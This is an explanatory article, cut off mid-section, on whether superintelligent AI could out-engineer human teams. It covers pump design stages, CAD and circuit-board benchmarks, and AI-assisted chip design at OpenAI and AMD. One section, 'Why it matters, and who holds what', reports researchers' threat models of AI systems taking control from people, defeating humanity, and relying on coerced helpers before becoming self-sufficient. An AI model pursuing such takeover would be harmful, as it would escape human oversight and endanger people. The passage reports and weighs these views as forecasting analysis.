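# Can superintelligent AI do physical engineering better than teams of human engineers?

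## What the question asks and how an engineering project runs

Physical engineering is the work of designing, building and testing physical things that have to work, such as pumps, aircraft, computer chips and whole factories. Software engineering is related, but a programmer can run a new program seconds after finishing it, while a pump maker has to wait for parts to be cast. Teams, often spread across several companies, do most large physical engineering today. Writers on the future of artificial intelligence disagree about whether a machine far more intelligent than any person could do this work better than such teams. Some expect it to complete decades of development in a few years. Others think the work depends so heavily on teamwork, skills that nobody has written down, and trial and error that greater intelligence would add little.

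The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills. His later definition, as given on Wikipedia, describes an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

Bostrom defines superintelligence by comparison with individual people. He denies that a company or the scientific community is a superintelligence, because neither is a single intellect and both do many things worse than one brain does (nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community"). A machine could therefore meet the definition and be far better than every living engineer, yet still do worse than an aircraft manufacturer with tens of thousands of staff. But the definition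 leaves open how the intellect is built, and a network of many computers would qualify, so it may be fairer to compare the manufacturer with thousands of cooperating copies. The definition also covers only thinking, so a system could meet it without having hands, a workshop or a budget.

The economist Noah Smith uses "superintelligence" more loosely. In Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*, he applies it to present systems, which combine the speed and memory of computers with a command of language and reasoning. He grants that people are still better at some things, so these systems don't meet Bostrom's standard.

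People often confuse three questions in this debate. The first is what current AI systems do when engineers give them design work. They usually act as agents, which are AI models that carry out a task in many steps, using software tools and reacting to the results. The second is what a superintelligence could do in principle, with unlimited access to machines and laboratories. The third is what it could do with limited access to factories and laboratories, which is probably how it would have to start.

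### From requirement to production: a pump

Even a water pump, one of the simplest serious engineering products, goes through eight stages. Suppose a water utility needs to raise 50 cubic metres of water an hour by 30 metres.

**Requirements.** Engineers turn the customer's need into a written specification: the flow, the height, a noise limit, a price, materials safe for drinking water, and three years of continuous running between overhauls. Much of the skill is finding out what the customer forgot to mention, such as sand in the well.

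**Concept.** The engineers use the specification to choose a working principle and a rough layout. Here they would probably pick a centrifugal pump, in which a spinning wheel with vanes (the impeller) flings water outward and a spiral casing turns the water's speed into pressure. To size the pump, they multiply density, gravity, flow and height (1,000 × 9.81 × 0.0139 × 30) to get a useful power of about 4.1 kilowatts. If the pump turns 70% of the shaft's power into useful lift, the motor has to deliver about 5.8 kilowatts, and at 2,900 revolutions a minute the impeller needs to be roughly 16 centimetres across. The team also agrees on the interfaces where separately designed parts meet, such as the coupling between the shaft and a bought-in motor.

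**Detailed design** turns the rough layout into exact geometry, materials and a parts list. Engineers model the geometry in CAD (computer-aided design) software. They give every dimension that matters a tolerance, which is how far a manufactured part may deviate from the stated size. For example, the seat for a bearing on a 35-millimetre shaft might have to be between 2 and 18 thousandths of a millimetre oversize. The bearing creeps round the shaft if the fit is too loose and runs hot if it is too tight.

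**Analysis.** Engineers next run simulations on the geometry, which means calculating how the design would behave instead of building and measuring it. They simulate the flow between the vanes, the stress in the casing and the vibration of the shaft, then pass on their predictions and a list of changes. Design and analysis usually repeat many times. Some requirements allow an automatic check, a program that determines without human judgement whether the design meets the requirement. A program can confirm that no two parts occupy the same space, or that the casing wall is as thick as the pressure formula requires, but no comparable program exists to check whether the shaft seal will survive three years of sandy water.

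**Prototype.** A workshop uses the drawings to build a prototype, a trial version that the team can learn from. The workshop also reports what it found while building it, for instance that the foundry's mould shifted and left one side of the casing thin.

**Test.** Technicians run the prototype on a rig at several flows, record height, power and vibration, and pressurise the casing well beyond its working pressure. The tests produce measurements and quite often reveal a failure that sends the team back to detailed design or an earlier stage. An endurance run of 8,000 hours occupies the rig for eleven months, whoever designed the pump. This is serial time, meaning time taken by steps that must follow one another and that extra workers cannot shorten.

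**Certification.** The maker assembles the drawings, calculations and measurements into evidence that the product is safe and legal, and so gains the right to sell it. For an ordinary pump in the European Union, the maker's own signed declaration is largely enough, but an aircraft manufacturer has to convince a regulator.

**Production** turns the approved design into pumps in quantity, with inspection records. It requires tooling, suppliers, assembly instructions and people who can follow them, and the thousandth pump has to match the first. Complaints from the field then inform the next set of requirements.

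Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification means showing that a design meets its written specification. Validation means showing, by comparison with the physical world, that a model or product is right for its purpose. A pump specified to lift 50 cubic metres of water an hour by 30 metres meets that requirement if it does so with clean water. But if the specification didn't mention that the water on site contains sand, and the seals fail within a month, the pump was wrong for the job. Simulations also need validation, so someone has to compare the predicted flow with a measured one before anyone relies on the prediction.

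Apart from occasional site visits, the first four stages involve only information, so an AI with nothing but a computer can attempt them. From the prototype onward, the project needs metal, machine tools, test rigs and time, and most validation happens in these later stages. A superintelligence's effect therefore depends partly on how many of the later failures it could foresee during the earlier stages.

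### Better in what way, and than whom

"Better" has at least five meanings here, and even when designing a pump, an AI could be better in one sense but not another. It might produce a better product, such as a pump that wastes less power or lasts longer. It might produce an equally good product sooner, or for less money. It might be more reliable, so that fewer of its projects end in a failed prototype or a recall. Or it might make something that no human team could make.

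An AI could be far ahead on one of these and level on another. AI Impacts (2022), a research project on the future of AI, points out that people already play noughts and crosses perfectly, and that human performance captures most of the possible value in many everyday tasks. A machine could still do those tasks much faster or more cheaply. The pump's efficiency has a similar limit. If a good existing model turns 75% of its shaft power into lift, a perfect one, which nobody can build, would cut the power it draws by a quarter, and no intelligence could save more on that duty. Cutting the design work from a year to a week would be a far larger change, but it would not show in the finished pump.

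The answer also depends on which human team the AI is compared with. The team might use only ordinary engineering software, such as CAD, simulation packages and parts databases, or it might use AI as well. A team with the same AI is much harder to beat, because it can always give the AI the whole job. The AI working alone does better only where the people add delay, cost or mistakes.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks we could eventually reach that point. Cotra describes a late milestone at which people would be "worse than useless" as contributors to any physical goal whose outcome an outsider could judge, such as mining ore or sending something into space. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, gave a different picture in a talk at a machine-learning conference. The text of the talk, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be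 left for us to work on?* (2026), ends with a vision of human and AI "co-superintelligence", in which AI amplifies what people can do. A result against the first comparator is little help in deciding which of them is right.

### Hiring, ordering and robots

The answer depends more on whether the AI may hire people and order parts, and on whether it has robots, than on fine distinctions about intelligence.

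Without money or permission to spend it, an AI can hand over files and advice. It could take a pump design through analysis, but would then have to wait for someone to build the pump. With money and permission to spend it, the AI could order castings from a foundry, pay a laboratory for time on a test rig and hire a fitter. It could then run the whole project, but only as fast as its suppliers worked.

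In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee consider an extreme version of this arrangement, a society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. Lee accepts that this could become possible in theory a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand people, working among millions of robots, could keep a sizeable population of AIs running. Lee thinks it would take far more, because a modern economy has mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces all over the world, and each may need a person there for the 1% of the job that a robot cannot do.

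Robots that could replace the people altogether would remove the dependence. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a milestone for this, an AI population that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. In the conversation with Lee, Cotra puts the chance of reaching it within ten years at better than even. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median is fifty. Smith writes in his essay that he would bet, though he may be wrong, that today's AI could defeat humanity with no added intelligence if it had lasting autonomy and memory, highly capable robots and a fully automated chain for producing more AI.

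### Why it matters, and who holds what

Many accounts of catastrophe from AI include a physical step. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a series of lectures on how AI systems might take control from people, Christiano (2026) lists drones, robots and new weapons among their possible advantages, along with hacking and persuasion. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) include bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the dangers of very rapid progress. Many such accounts assume that an AI could develop weapons, industry or new technology with little human help. If it could not, it would still need many people, who might notice what it was doing or refuse to help. Cotra thinks an AI that meant to exterminate humanity would have to be self-sufficient. She also worries about the stage before that, when an AI needs only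 hundreds or thousands of helpers, because a small group of coerced or willing people might then be enough. The danger would remain even if physical engineering were slow. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could still come to outnumber people and command more resources.

Cotra makes the boldest of the well-known claims about speed. She expects that after AI research is automated, a vast population of superhuman agents will probably invent technology radically faster than people could. A year or two into that process, she expects "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule). She told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that there is a pretty good chance of something like 10,000 years of progress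 by 2050. Such views rest partly on a premise that goes back at least to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2009), that human brain power is arguably the chief factor limiting how fast civilisation develops.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe a superintelligence would soon stop needing people to do physical work for it, because it could use people and existing laboratories to build its own technology. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that most people underestimate how radical AI's benefits could be, though he expects the pace of physical experiments to slow progress. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor, whom Noahpinion quotes, think AI can greatly outperform trained people on few real-world cognitive tasks, especially when those people work in teams with simple automated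 tools. The AI researcher François Chollet believes that intelligence has an upper bound and that people with good tools are already fairly near it.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) splits Cotra's claim in two. The research group finds it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it had automated AI research. It is much less sure that a shortage of excellent workers is the main obstacle to such technologies, because hardly anyone has worked out how hard any particular one would be to build. It proposes picking a specific technology, stating how many AIs there are, how fast they run and what physical equipment they control, and then estimating the time and resources they would need. The estimate can start with AIs at the level of top human experts, so nobody has to model a superintelligence first. If a billion of these AIs could do the job in a few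 years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. If they could not, people can then debate which further abilities would make the difference.

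## Designing parts and circuit boards

Software can produce the exact geometry of a part in two ways. In the older method, an engineer turns the problem into a set of numbers and a program searches for the best values. This was already beating human designers on some narrow problems twenty years ago. In the newer method, a language model (an AI model trained largely on text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude) writes a program that builds the part step by step. This method is far more general and makes many more mistakes, though its scores rose quickly during 2026.

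### Searching within a fixed description

Topology optimisation, the best-known example of the older method, decides where a part should have material and where it should have none. Suppose the water pump needs a bracket to hold its motor. The engineer has to supply a lot of information before the program runs. AI Central's *Fabrication Engineering* lists it for Fusion 360, a commercial CAD package: the regions that must stay solid (around the bolt holes, say), the regions that must stay empty so that a spanner can get in, the loads, the material and the manufacturing method. In the commonest version of the method, the engineer also caps the amount of material, perhaps at 30% of the available space. The program then goes through these steps:

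1. It divides the space into small cells, perhaps 100,000 of them, and gives each a density between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). Every cell starts at 0.3.
2. It simulates the bracket under load and calculates how far each cell moves. Multiplying each force by the movement at the point where it acts, and adding up the results, gives the compliance. A stiffer bracket has a lower compliance.
3. It calculates how much the compliance would fall if each cell became slightly denser. The cells under the most strain have the most to gain.
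4. It moves material from the cells with little to gain to those with a lot, keeping the total at 30%. It also averages neighbouring cells slightly, because otherwise the pattern tends to break up into a checkerboard.
5. It goes back to step 2, and stops when the densities hardly change.

A solid steel part can't contain half-dense cells, so the program penalizes them. It usually calculates a cell's stiffness by multiplying the full stiffness by the cube of the cell's density. A cell with a density of 0.5 then uses half as much material as a full cell but provides only an eighth of the stiffness (0.5³ = 0.125), so the search moves towards cells that are nearly full or nearly empty.

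The result often looks like a bone or a branching root, and it is usually stiffer for its weight than a part an engineer would have drawn. But the program removes any material not needed to carry the loads the engineer specified. If the engineer forgot that fitters will stand on the bracket, the optimised version might snap under a weight that a less efficient hand-drawn one would have survived.

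NASA used a different kind of search to design an antenna for Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites launched in 2006. The engineers described an antenna as a short list of instructions for extending and bending a wire. A program generated many random lists, simulated the radio performance of each antenna, kept the better ones, then combined and altered them to make the next generation. The final design looked like a bent paper clip. By the team's account, it performed better than the conventional antenna that a contractor had designed for the same mission. When the planned orbit changed, the team changed the scoring and had a new antenna within about a month. People still decided that the antenna would be a bent wire, how large it could be and what counted as good reception.

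### Writing a part as a program

A language-model agent can instead start from a sentence, such as a request for a round steel flange 120 millimetres across and 12 thick, with a 40-millimetre central bore and six 9-millimetre bolt holes. The agent writes a few lines of code that draw a circle, extend it into a disc, and cut the bore and the six bolt holes. It runs the code in a CAD system, which returns either an error message or a solid body. The agent then measures the body. Its volume should be about 116 cubic centimetres, so a reading of 131 would mean that the bore, which should remove 15 cubic centimetres of steel, was not cut. The agent corrects the code and runs it again, and may also look at a picture of the result. It continues until its checks pass, but any errors the checks don't cover stay in the part.

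Professional CAD files are parametric, meaning that they record the steps and dimensions that produced a part as well as its shape, so an engineer can change one number and the dependent features update. AI Central reports that tools that generate a solid directly from a sentence omit this record, along with tolerances and materials, and that one produced noticeably different geometry when given the same prompt twice. The same article describes MechStyle, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology system that restyles existing 3D models. Only 26% of AI-restyled models were still strong enough for use, but all 30 test models passed when MechStyle ran a stress simulation during the restyling and blocked changes that weakened the part. Much of the agents' advantage over direct generators probably comes from being able to check a design while making it, as MechStyle does.

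*BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could write CAD programs for industrial parts. The benchmark has 17,900 programs for parts from 106 families, and it scores models on whether their code runs and whether the resulting shape matches the target. In a blog post with the same title, Zhang (2026) says the models got the outlines roughly right almost everywhere, but not the engineering details. They left out screw threads and fillets (rounded edges that reduce stress), and they set draft angles, the slight tapers that let a moulded part slide out of its mould, to zero. The models were worst at editing existing programs, which Zhang says makes up most CAD work.

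Four months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported a score of 95.9% on this benchmark's task of rebuilding parts from pictures. The software company Vellum relays the figure, along with 84.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI noted that it had changed the settings for the Claude runs, so the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude may not mean much, but the gain over GPT-5.6 Sol is easier to trust.

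### What a score of 61% means

Chen, Xia and Mao (2026) set a harder test in *Parametric CAD Bench v3* and described its scoring in unusual detail. They work at gNucleus AI, which also wrote the tasks. Agents must produce editable files in FreeCAD, a free CAD program, for 100 tasks. In 30 tasks the agent creates a part from a written description, in another 30 it creates a part and then a modified version, and in the other 40 it rebuilds a part from an engineering drawing.

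A program first applies several pass-or-fail gates. The file must contain one solid body built from editable features, for instance, and the overall dimensions must be within 10% of those of a hidden reference part. If the part passes, the program compares it with the reference in five ways, each producing a subscore *q* between 0 and 1. Four of them cover volume, total surface area, the area of each type of surface, and the moments of inertia (which depend on how the material is distributed). The program combines these four into

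*p* = (0.05 *q*(surface types) + 0.175 *q*(volume) + 0.175 *q*(area) + 0.10 *q*(moments)) / 0.50

and then multiplies by a term for alignment, which measures how well the centres of the part's faces line up with those of the reference:

*g* = *p* × (0.5 + 0.5 *q*(alignment)).

If a part passes the gates and every subscore is 1 except volume, which is 0, then *p* is (0.05 + 0.175 + 0.10) / 0.50 = 0.65, the alignment term is 1, and the geometry score is 0.65. If only the alignment subscore is 0, *p* is 1 and the geometry score is 0.5.

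Neither number closely matches how useful the part is. The volume subscore falls to 0 at an error of 1%. A plate that should be 8 millimetres thick would therefore get no marks for volume at 8.08 millimetres, though a machine shop would accept that error on many dimensions. A bracket with its faces in the wrong places might not fit anything and still get half of its geometry score. A correct part can also lose marks for alignment if the agent built it with a different set of faces.

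The program also checks the part's named dimensions. In tasks with ten or more dimensions, each one that is wrong or that the program can't find takes a tenth off the specification score, *s*. The reward for a single part is 2*gs* / (*g* + *s*), which is 0 if either score is 0. The part with the wrong volume would get 0.79 if all its dimensions passed.

Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model released in September 2026, had the highest average reward, at 61.03%, and Astra averaged 56.87%. The rewards include partial credit, so 61% is not the share of parts that were right. Across all 13 systems that Chen and colleagues tested, only 15 of the 100 tasks had any attempt that earned a perfect reward, and 30% of attempts earned nothing.

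Individual results were erratic. One task was a flat plate with diagonal bracing, 18 openings and 86 specified dimensions. Fable 5.1 rebuilt it almost exactly, with a reward of 0.999, while nine of the 13 systems got zero. On a forked connector with 44 dimensions, the older Opus 5 was the only system with a perfect result, and Opus 5.5 got 0.615. Some of this variation may be luck, because each system had one official attempt per task, but an engineering office would still have to check every file.

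### Right part, wrong place

BenchCAD 2.0, which appeared on 12 October 2026 as a successor to the May benchmark, tests six kinds of task, including putting parts together. The 100 unpublished problems in its core set also include building parts from dimensioned drawings and working out the electrical connections of circuit boards. Innovation Post's *Dal disegno al pezzo* reports average scores of 0.59 for Astra, 0.57 for Opus 5.5 and 0.41 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

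The most common error was putting parts in the wrong place. Among the types of part that scored zero in assemblies, 83% to 96%, depending on the model, had the right shape but the wrong position. In one assembly, a rotating clamp with 36 jaws, Astra worked out two possible positions for the jaws and submitted the wrong one. Every jaw was 22 millimetres off, though such a clamp can still look right in a picture.

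On a circuit board with 101 components, Astra merged the 3.3-volt line, the 5-volt line, another supply line and ground into a single connection. A board built that way would short-circuit its own power supply. The researchers observed that the submitted answers had not been checked specifically for short circuits or missing connections. Circuit-board software has had such automatic checks for decades, so existing tools could probably have prevented this failure. The misplaced clamp jaws may be harder to catch. A collision check finds parts that occupy the same space, but it would miss a jaw that sits in empty space 22 millimetres from where it should be. Catching that error may require knowing what the clamp has to grip.

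Small error rates add up in a product with many parts. If a system placed each of 100 parts correctly 99% of the time, and the errors were independent, only 37% of its assemblies would contain no error (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To get 99% of the assemblies right, it would have to place 99.99% of the parts correctly. Real errors aren't independent, as the 36 jaws show, and one correction might have fixed all 36. Still, an average score is a poor guide to how many finished assemblies would work.

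Designing a new circuit board usually starts with a schematic, a diagram of the components and their connections. The engineer then places the components on the board, routes copper tracks between them and produces the files for the factory. In 2024, Hackaday looked at language models and circuit design and concluded that you might as well do everything by hand. OpenAI says that Astra can go from a schematic to a fully routed board in KiCad, a free program for this work. Hackaday's *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?* (2026) describes a test by EEBench, a benchmark for electrical-engineering agents. Astra scored 69.3%, give or take 10 points, which is about level with Opus 5, but it was cheaper and faster. EEBench is run by the developers of Atopile, a tool for writing circuit boards as code. They aim Atopile largely at AI agents, so they have a commercial interest in how such agents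 look, although Hackaday reports that they also see a long way to go before hardware engineers lose their jobs. Routing is only one step, and most boards also need independent review and thorough testing before a production run.

### Designing to a requirement

Most of the tasks so far have a known answer that the agent has to reproduce. Some benchmarks come closer to design, because the system gets a requirement and any design that meets it passes.

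*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early benchmark called EngDesign, with 101 tasks in nine fields ranging from robotics and load-bearing structures to operating systems. One kind of task is to design a controller that keeps a stirred tank at the right temperature. Countless controllers would work, so a program extracts the model's design from its answer and tests it, often in an engineering simulator. The best model, OpenAI's o3, passed 34.38% of the time. No model passed any of the five tasks on analogue chips (which handle continuously varying signals), and none exceeded 29% in mechanical systems. The models date from early 2025, so these results are now useful mainly as a baseline.

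*SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a similar approach with newer systems. Its 101 tasks span ten fields, including batteries, aircraft and medical devices. The agent receives a written specification and has to build a working model of the system in Simulink, a program that simulates machines as diagrams of connected blocks. The evaluators check that the agent delivered a file that runs and contains the required functions and connections. They then simulate the model in normal operation, at its limits and with faults, and score it from 0 to 100 on up to six measures, such as accuracy and recovery after a disturbance. They combine these scores by weighted multiplication, so a zero on any measure makes the overall score zero.

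The best system, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 42.86, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41.72. The reference systems averaged 96.01. Opus 4.8 delivered a file in about 95% of its runs, but only 77% contained the required functions and connections, and many of those performed poorly. Anthropic has released two newer versions of Opus since, so the best current score is probably higher.

Two engineers independently rated 30 of the models in SimuVerity without knowing their scores, and their average ratings put the models in nearly the same order as the evaluators' program did (a rank correlation of 0.94, against 0.87 between the two engineers). Models that resembled the reference did not reliably work better, which is a reason for caution about every benchmark that scores likeness to a known part. Of 39 models that experts judged close to the reference in structure, seven scored zero. Among models that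 passed the initial checks, those that differed most from the reference averaged 61.2 and the closest ones averaged 59.8.

Other tests apply the same idea to CAD. *CADEngBench* (2026) checks whether a part changes predictably when someone alters a dimension, responds correctly to load, and connects to other parts through valid joints. It found current models weak at precise assembly and at edits that affect how a part works. Dhruv Saini's *CAD-bench*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, has only 17 tasks, ranging from simple solids to matching screw threads and gear trains. Chen and colleagues report that it measures thread profiles and simulates the motion of the assembled parts.

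### How far the scores carry

None of these benchmarks seems to include a score for human engineers on the same tasks, so none can directly show that an AI designs better than a team. The closest is the 96.01 scored by SimuVerity's reference systems, but experts based the tests on how those systems behaved, and presumably nobody built them under a time limit. Speed matters to the comparison. Astra needed about 14 minutes and a little over $3 in model fees for an average task in Parametric CAD Bench. A person would probably need hours to model the plate with 86 dimensions, and people make mistakes too.

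A fast agent that is often wrong can still help a team that checks its work. Engineers at Chip Ganassi Racing, an American motor-racing team, are trying out OpenAI's models on parts that exist only as physical objects. The agent turns a 3D scan into an editable CAD model and drawings, an engineer points out errors, and the agent corrects them. Innovation Post suggests that a company trying this record the hours to the first correct file and the number of revisions, to tell whether the agent saved work or only moved it to a later stage. OpenAI hasn't published these figures. Its post *Accelerating engineering for the physical world* (3 November 2026) says that OpenAI's models already help its own hardware teams iterate faster. Diario TI's *OpenAI usó GPT-6 Astra para diseñar un dispositivo de hardware* reports that those teams used 23 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes)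 in October as in February, but notes that this measures use and not time saved.

The larger difficulty is that reconstructing a known part from an engineering drawing doesn't test whether an agent can choose what to build, because whoever made the drawing has already picked the working principle, the material and every dimension. An agent that rebuilds a pump casing perfectly hasn't shown that it would have chosen a centrifugal pump, or asked about sand in the well. Recent gains are also concentrated in this kind of work. Between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released two months apart, the overall score on Parametric CAD Bench rose by ten points. About 87% of that gain came from the drawing tasks, where scores rose from 62.64% to 84.66%. Scores for creating parts from a description rose by only 1.4 points and for editing by 3.2, on 30 tasks each, which could easily be chance. A forecast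 based on the overall score would therefore overstate progress on tasks that leave more of the design to the agent.

The present failures are weak evidence, though, of what AI will be able to do. Astra scored almost 27 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same benchmark, for about $26 more in total fees. OpenAI says that a newer, unreleased model scored 0.875 on BenchCAD 2.0, against 0.594 for Astra. Nobody outside the company can check that yet, but a jump of this size would be in line with the other results. Errors such as merged power lines should also disappear early, because an automatic check can catch them easily, agents can run the check before they submit anything, and developers can use the same checks to train the next model.

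A superintelligence would need little beyond a computer at this stage of a project. If someone can write an automatic check for every requirement, and the simulations behind the checks are accurate, it is hard to see how a human team would keep an advantage. NASA's search program beat human designers under roughly those conditions, with almost no intelligence. A language-model agent can also choose how to describe the design, which NASA's engineers had to do by hand.

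When OpenAI used Astra to design a small voice-controlled device, the design needed several rounds of revision before a factory could make it, partly because the model hadn't consistently kept within manufacturing limits. A superintelligence would presumably know those limits better, and it might well catch requirements the engineer had forgotten, such as that a bracket must support fitters standing on it. These benchmarks don't measure how much better it would be at catching such requirements, because in all of them people have already decided what the design has to do.

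## Designing chips

Chip design probably comes closer than any other branch of physical engineering to having an automatic check for every requirement. Engineers write most of a chip as code, and programs can test most of what it will do before a factory makes it. AI should therefore do well here early. OpenAI says it already has, because the company's own chip contains circuits that its models redesigned.

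### From specification to first silicon

Engineers designing a small processor first write a specification of which instructions it must carry out, how fast it must run, and how much power and area it may use. A smaller chip is cheaper because a factory can print more copies on each disc of silicon. Engineers abbreviate power, performance and area to PPA, and improving one often makes another worse.

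They then describe the circuit in code called RTL (register-transfer level). It looks like software, but it describes hardware whose parts all work at once. The code specifies which values the chip stores and how the circuit calculates the next values at each tick of a clock.

Synthesis software converts the code into a network of standard cells, which are tiny ready-made circuits. One cell might output a 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. The factory supplies a library of these cells, with the area, power use and delay of each. Layout software then places the cells and routes the wires between them. At 1.48 gigahertz, the clock ticks every 0.68 billionths of a second, and each signal normally has to reach its destination before the next tick. If a signal arrives late, the engineers may have to move cells or rewrite the code.

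After a last round of checks (sign-off), the company sends the layout to the factory (tape-out). The factory makes a set of masks, the stencils for printing each layer, and starts production. Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, estimated that one planned processor would take 4 to 4.5 months to come back from a fairly advanced factory. When the first chips arrive, engineers power them up, run software on them and measure their speed and power use.

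A new leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million and takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months, according to Krishna, Krishna and Chin in *Design Conductor* (2026). They work for Verkor, which sells automated chip design, so they have some reason to stress the cost. They also report that checking is often estimated to account for more than half the total spending.

### What the checks miss

Engineers can do nearly all of this checking on a computer. They simulate the RTL and compare its outputs with those of a trusted model. When someone rewrites a circuit, a program can try to prove that the new version always behaves like the old one. Timing software adds up the delays along each path, and layout software checks for wires that are too thin or too close together.

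These programs work well partly because the factory has already measured its transistors and wires on earlier chips. Much of the validation is therefore done before a project starts. A pump designer has no comparable library of measurements showing how shaft seals perform in sandy water.

The checks still miss things. An adder for two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, so testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years. Engineers can often prove a small circuit correct without trying every input, but this is much harder for a whole processor. A chip can also match a specification that is itself wrong. And engineers can only approximately model some physical effects, such as brief drops in voltage when many circuits switch at once, which also depend on software that may not exist yet.

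Errors often get through to manufacturing. In a 2024 survey by Siemens and the Wilson Research Group, only about 14% of chip projects got a first version that could go into production without a revision. A revision can require new masks and add several months. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the cost of a set of masks for the most advanced factories at more than $30 million.

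### Jalapeño

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is for inference, which means running trained AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), OpenAI did the core design, and the chip company Broadcom contributed connectivity and other expertise.

OpenAI's engineers began using its o3-mini model on the design in early 2025. OpenAI says its models looked for smaller or faster versions of arithmetic circuits, for instance by letting two operations share hardware. One redesigned multiplier used about 15% less cell area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. The team estimates that the models' changes cut standard-cell area by about 13% in the vector unit, which does many calculations in parallel, and by 10% in the matrix unit.

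These circuits worked in the finished chips. But the percentages apply to only two units, so the saving on the whole chip must be smaller. For example, if the vector unit's cells filled 10% of the chip and the matrix unit's filled 30%, the chip would shrink by about 4%.

OpenAI also says AI shortened the project. Its head of hardware, Richard Ho, says it took nine months to go from first RTL to tape-out, compared with the usual 18 months to two years. In Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, he adds that teams that take the usual time often start with existing designs, while his team started with none.

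The comparison rests on Ho's own estimate of what is normal, and the accounts of the schedule don't quite agree. OpenAI (2026) described the nine months as running from "design to production". Ho dated the start of the work to November 2025, but OpenAI was testing finished chips by June 2026, seven months later. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out, which they still call extremely fast. The chip's designers also made the job easier by avoiding difficult techniques such as stacking chips. Ho expects other projects to go faster with AI than without it, but he doesn't promise that they will be finished in nine months.

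A later revision of Jalapeño reportedly does up to 25% more work per watt than the first. Tom's Hardware suspects the original design contained oversights, but doesn't know whether people or AI made them. The first version may have been usable, but a gain that large suggests the AI-assisted team left a lot of room for improvement at its first tape-out.

Shan and colleagues visited OpenAI's laboratories and report that Jalapeño beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test on several AI models. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* cautions that OpenAI reported the performance figures itself, and that Nvidia's GB300 still does 20% to 25% more work per chip package. Even if Jalapeño is the better chip, its lead is weak evidence of AI's skill as a designer, because nobody has separated what AI contributed from what the engineers did.

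### AMD and the choice of baseline

OpenAI then used its models on designs by AMD, which has made processors for decades. OpenAI reports PPA improvements of up to 14% on circuits for AMD's flagship graphics chip, compared with versions that AMD had already heavily optimised. The models rewrote the RTL and used chip-design software from Synopsys to confirm that each circuit still behaved the same way. OpenAI says the work achieved roughly a year of progress in less than five months. AMD also confirmed single-digit percentage gains on parts of its next processor, according to OpenAI, and has sent some of the graphics changes to be manufactured.

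"Up to 14%" is the best result, not the average, and OpenAI doesn't say how much of it was power, speed or area. AMD seems to have published no figures of its own. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, wrote that she was "proud of these fantastic results" (quoted in Asianet Newsable, *Why Is AMD Stock Rising Overnight?*). Both companies gain from good news. AMD has given OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, and that right depends partly on AMD's share price (OpenAI, 2025). AMD's decision to manufacture the changes is better evidence than Su's praise, because a faulty circuit would cost AMD millions.

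An older dispute shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that an AI program could arrange a chip's large blocks in under six hours, and that its layouts matched or beat those that human experts took months to produce. Google used the program, later named AlphaChip, on its own AI chips. A team led by Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and found that commercial software and a much older search technique often did better. The Google researchers replied that Kahng's team had skipped the program's preliminary training and used far too little computing power. *Nature* investigated and let the paper stand with an addendum, but the critics weren't satisfied.

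The makers of chip-design software now sell agents too, and their figures have the same problem. Synopsys claims that its agents finish verification up to 50 times faster. The comparison is with Synopsys's own workflows without the agents, according to Tom's Hardware's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*. Its rival Cadence claims to have cut a typical five-week round of verification to less than a day, according to Express Computer. Each company says its agents have reached "Level 5" autonomy on its own scale. Synopsys's older AI tool, which searches for better settings for its design software, has a longer record, with more than 100 production tape-outs since 2020.

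### A test on two processors

OpenAI also ran a more controlled test, with 9,881 scored runs on two small open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. Both use RISC-V, a free standard for the instructions a processor can execute. In one task, the models received the existing RTL and had to make the processor faster. In the other, they designed a processor from written requirements and templates for its connections.

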